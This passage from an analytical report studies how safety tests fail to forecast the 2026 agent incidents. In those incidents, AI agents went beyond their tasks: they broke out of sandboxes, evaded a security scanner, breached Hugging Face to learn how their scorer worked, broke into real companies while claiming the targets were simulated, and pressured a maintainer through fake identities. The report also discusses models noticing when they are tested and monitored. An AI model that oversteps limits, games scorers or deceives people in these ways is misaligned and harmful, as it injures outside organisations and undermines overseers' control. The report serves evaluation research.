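Anthropic acknowledges the same difficulty in its 2026 Risk Report. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers can detect, which would make good test results weaker evidence of alignment. It also thinks the models may understand how they are monitored better than researchers believe, which would make it harder to rule out that they could exploit gaps in the monitoring.

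Anthropic has responded by building tests from real internal transcripts and realistic infrastructure, and it also relies on other arguments for safety. However, *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that open models' awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario looked. Evaluators might therefore gain more from giving the coding agent a believable reason to touch the forbidden script than from adding thousands of realistic files around it.

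### What a surviving ranking is good for

The test gave the wrong success rates but still helped to compare models. OpenAI reports that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. A company choosing between two models could therefore count the higher score in that model's favour, but could not use either score to forecast how many warnings the agent would ignore per thousand tasks.

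Even if the company corrected every score by adding 23.8 points, the midpoint between the smallest and largest differences, its forecasts for some models would still be wrong by 13.6 points. The company also could not have calculated this correction in advance, because it depends on the real results.

The ranking can also fail when two scores are close. Suppose one model scores 50% in the test and another scores 40%. If the first does 10.2 points better in real use and the second does 37.4 points better, their real success rates are 60.2% and 77.4%, so the test ranked them in the wrong order. With only six models, some agreement between the rankings could also be due to chance, since a test unrelated to real behaviour would put at least 12 of the 15 pairs in the right order about 7% of the time.

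Comparisons between successive versions need particular care. Hsu and Arnesen found the largest gaps in models that most often stated an incorrect aim. If a new version of the coding agent speculates more about its tests and often guesses wrong, its score could fall even though it has become more careful in the live repository. Evaluators can check for this by recording the aims each version states and repeating the test with the correct aim named.

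OpenAI has started to directly track the gap between tests and real use. But a developer can measure this gap only once people are using the model, at least inside the company. The first forecast for a new model therefore has to rely on the gap measured in earlier models, which varied by 27 points among the six models studied.

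## The 2026 incidents in which agents acted outside their tests

Hsu and Arnesen could compare tests with real use because they knew which decisions to look for. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) discovered failures they had not been looking for, in which agents went beyond their tasks and sometimes attacked real organisations. Nobody had made numerical forecasts of these incidents, so we can't calculate a forecast error. But we can ask what the evaluators had tested, what was different when the agent failed, and whether earlier results pointed to the failure.

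### An agent that didn't give up

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. When employees began using the model under monitoring, it failed in ways that the company's existing evaluations had not captured.

In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the public benchmark it was working on called for posting them on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The sandbox blocked access to GitHub, but the model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted its results to GitHub. In another case, a security scanner blocked the model's attempt to obtain other systems' private solutions, and the model found a way around the scanner.

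Earlier models had stopped at such barriers, which made the barriers look more effective than they were. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of finding a way through. An agent that gives up after two attempts gets through in about 2% of runs, while one that makes 200 attempts gets through in 87%. A short test can't show whether an agent respects a barrier or just runs out of time. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, so good behavior in the first ten minutes may not predict behavior hours later.

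### The Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit security vulnerabilities. It was a capability test, so OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. The agents worked in sandboxes meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other, but some reached the internet, broke into parts of the AI platform Hugging Face and took private data. OpenAI's technical report attributes most of this to an internal research model trained for persistence and collaboration between agents. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

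OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through a shared software service, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had begun looking for ways to cheat because their task was unintentionally impossible. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating, but it didn't.

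Tests of single agents would have missed much of this. Wijk and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board quickly joined the attack, although they recognised it was outside their task. The rule that n clean runs limit the failure rate to about 3/n assumes the runs are independent, but here one agent's discovery changed the situation for hundreds of others. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, which a forecaster who expected each agent to pursue only its own score would not have predicted.

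OpenAI's own records contained several warnings:

- On 8 May, an agent in training could not reach files it needed and tried to get around its network restrictions. Within days, agents were leaving each other notes.
- By 26 May, agents had reached the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run. They decided that they did not need to stop it.
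- On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken over the shared service. OpenAI shut it down, closed the known weaknesses and resumed the evaluations on 7 July.

The next day, agents found new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. These warnings would have supported a forecast of further escapes, but they came from training runs and security alerts, and the people in charge of incident response did not understand why the message board mattered. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the signals could have prompted an earlier response. Its training had also sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

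### Three models and a real target

After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic searched 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, across six runs, in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems. All three happened during capture-the-flag exercises, where an agent must break into a fictional company's machine to find a hidden piece of information. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where the models could look, but a configuration error had left the internet connection open.

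The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7 carried on.** It found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one and gained access to its data. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.
- **Claude Mythos 5 reasoned itself back into a simulation.** It planned to publish a malicious software package, and noted that this would be wrong on the real internet. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the date was 2026, and went ahead. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database.
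- **An internal research model stopped.** Its intended target had shut down, so it searched elsewhere and broke into another company's system. It had tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. Later it recognised a real company's name and ended the attack.

The research model was the newest of the three. In July, Anthropic said the pattern was consistent with more advanced models responding better, but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. Results it reported in September supported that warning. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run from the moment the model recognised the company, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, so a forecast based on the original run would usually have been wrong.

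The model might still have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time. But if whatever kept it going the first time continued to apply, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

In further replays, the researchers edited what each model had seen or thought, then let it continue.

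| Model | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | None | Acted against the real company in 69% of replays |
| Opus 4.7 | Record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly always only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | Explicit prohibition in a user message | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | Stronger evidence that the internet was real | Mentioned this possibility in 88% of replays instead of 11%, but went ahead about as often (45%) |
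| Mythos 5 | Plain statement that the host was on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route, though 22% looked for a simulated alternative |
| Research model | Real company's name replaced by a fictitious one | Stopped in 0% instead of 5.5% |
| Research model | Statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | Stopped in 100% |

Evidence that the target was real had no effect on Opus 4.7, but evidence about permission had a large effect. Evidence that the target was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote much more than how it acted. A warning that worked on one model therefore might not work on another.

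A test of whether Mythos 5 could recognise a real system would also have been misleading. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool response on its own, they judged 79% of the responses to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly made that judgement for only about 1% of its actions. A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. A short test, in which every instruction is recent, would therefore overestimate how well the model obeys instructions during a long task.

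Anthropic has withdrawn its July claim that the models attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and were reckless about possible harm. It had seen milder forms of both behaviours before, but its audits had not led it to expect anything this severe. It had never tested models on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within the exercise's scope.

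One earlier result had hinted at the problem. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised on impossible tasks that rewarded accepting failure. The version without those tasks scored slightly worse in alignment evaluations, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic chose that version because employees found it more usable. The company is now reasonably confident that leaving out the impossible tasks was a mistake.

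The harness also affected whether a model could stop. In a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic's first search missed, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke its own target and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. The model tried seven more times during the run and also attacked outside systems. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a working command to end the task, the model always used it within four turns of losing its target. A forecast of how often an agent will attack outside systems therefore depends partly on whether the harness lets it end the task.

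### Unsanctioned actions in UK tests

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security exercise across seven models and two simulated networks. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and created false identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that real-world harm resulted.

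The institute had given the agents internet access so they could download tools. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because earlier experience had not suggested that models with safety training needed that instruction. Some prompts also misled agents into believing that they couldn't solve the exercise without going beyond its scope. But this explains only part of the conduct, because agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had the information they needed.

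Earlier results had indicated what kind of failure to expect, but not how severe it would be. The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* notes that every frontier model cheated in a recent UK AISI test for cheating. One might have forecast from that result that agents would break the rules of a security exercise. Deceiving a real person over a long period went much further, and the institute had not anticipated it.

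### Why the rates aren't comparable

Incidents occurred in 0.004% of the runs in Anthropic's July review and 8.2% of those in UK AISI's tests, a rate nearly 2,000 times higher. The conditions were very different, so these rates do not show that the agents in the UK tests were 2,000 times as dangerous. Conditions in OpenAI's evaluation were also very different.

| | OpenAI's July evaluation | Anthropic's July review | UK AISI's exercise |
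|---|---|---|---|
| Agents or runs involved | About 700 agents | 6 runs | 10 runs |
| Total | Tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the message board | 141,006 runs | 122 runs |
| Internet access | Blocked until agents broke through | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Safeguards | Production safeguards off | Production safeguards off | Developers' filters against cyber misuse off |
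| Instructions | Exploit a specified vulnerability | No internet access, but no limits on where to search | No ban on targeting outsiders; some prompts misconfigured |

Anthropic's total includes every run in which a model could have obtained internet access, even if it had no reason to look for it. If only 60 of those runs combined an open connection with a task that the agent couldn't complete as intended, the rate for such runs would be 10%, not 0.004%. OpenAI's rate also depends on which agents are counted. The 700 attackers were about 58% of the agents on the message board, but at most a few per cent of all those launched.

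The count also depends on which models were run. In the UK runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). These runs were not fully independent, because some agents reused accounts and materials that earlier ones had left behind. The count also depends on how thorough the search is. After discovering the incident it had missed, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

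### Turning incidents into tests

OpenAI paused access to its long-horizon model and wrote new evaluations based on the failures it had observed. It says that improving the model's results on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in use, but gives no figures. Over the same period, it also trained the model to remember instructions for longer, added a monitor that reads whole trajectories and gave users more control. Without figures for each measure, outsiders can't tell how well the evaluation results alone would have predicted the improvement.

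OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct than before and missed only cases that OpenAI judged minor. In its post of 20 July, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention since restoring access several weeks earlier. The same day, its investigators linked agents in its cyber evaluations to the Hugging Face breach. Those evaluations ran without the production safeguards, so OpenAI could not use the better record in monitored use to predict how agents would behave in them.

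Anthropic built three tests from the year's incidents, using an auditor agent and simulated systems. The first reproduced the capture-the-flag exercises, including conduct seen in the UK runs. The second gave agents coding tasks that they couldn't finish without trying to leave their sandbox. The third was a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. The table shows the share of runs with misconduct for four of the models.

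| Model | Severe harm in capture-the-flag test | Tried to leave sandbox | Attacked simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

The capture-the-flag test reproduces Mythos 5's misconduct, so it would probably have revealed the risk of that incident beforehand. But its rates don't predict how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because the auditor tried to provoke misconduct and Anthropic doesn't know how often agents meet impossible tasks with unclear permissions in real work. The models also caused severe harm only after describing some part of the situation as fake, which it was. Some might have stopped if the systems had been real, but that is hard to rely on because Mythos 5 gave the same justification when the systems were real.

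The Hugging Face test fits one incident but misses another. Mythos 5 never attacked the simulated platform, so an evaluator who relied on this test alone would have cleared it, even though it had broken into a real company's database and took most of the unsanctioned actions in the UK runs. The test could detect a model prone to attacking, since a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to reward hack attacked in 38% of runs.

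The results of Anthropic's replays of the original incidents varied just as much. Opus 5 declined to continue in every replay where it took over from Mythos 5 once Mythos 5 had committed to its plan. It almost never declined when it took over from the research model just before the attack on neighbouring systems. These replays covered a single turn and began with another model's actions, so they are weak evidence of what Opus 5 would do from the start. They do show that a model can pass a test based on one incident and fail a test based on another.

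The rate of completed attacks in a simulation depends on both propensity (how often a model attempts an attack) and capability (how often its attempts succeed). Suppose two models each attempt an attack on outside systems in 40% of runs, but the first succeeds in 75% of its attempts and the second in 15%. The first will complete an attack in 30% of runs and the second in 6%, entirely because of the difference in skill. To forecast how often each model will try, evaluators would also need to count failed attempts.

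The UK incidents are too few to check a simulated rate closely. GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned actions in one of 35 runs, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 15%, even if the runs were independent.

Tests based on incidents are more likely to predict the next failure if they vary the cause as well as the setting. In most of these incidents, an agent couldn't finish its task as intended and kept going. For the coding agent, a narrow test would repeat a case in which it deleted a failing check. A broader test would block its work in many ways, such as with a missing file, an absent reviewer or a contradictory instruction, and record whether it stops. To find out whether the broader test predicts how the agent handles new obstacles, evaluators would have to leave out one kind of obstacle while improving the agent, then test the agent on it.

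Anthropic has some evidence that this approach can work. It trained a version of Mythos 5 on a wider range of situations designed to teach proper limits, then scored how biased its reasoning was in 12 separate scenarios, from 1 (least biased) to 10 (most biased). This version averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. However, the scenarios resembled the incidents that prompted the research, including the publication of malicious packages. Anthropic is now extending its tests to runs of thousands of turns, impossible tasks and groups of agents, all of which played a part in the 2026 incidents.
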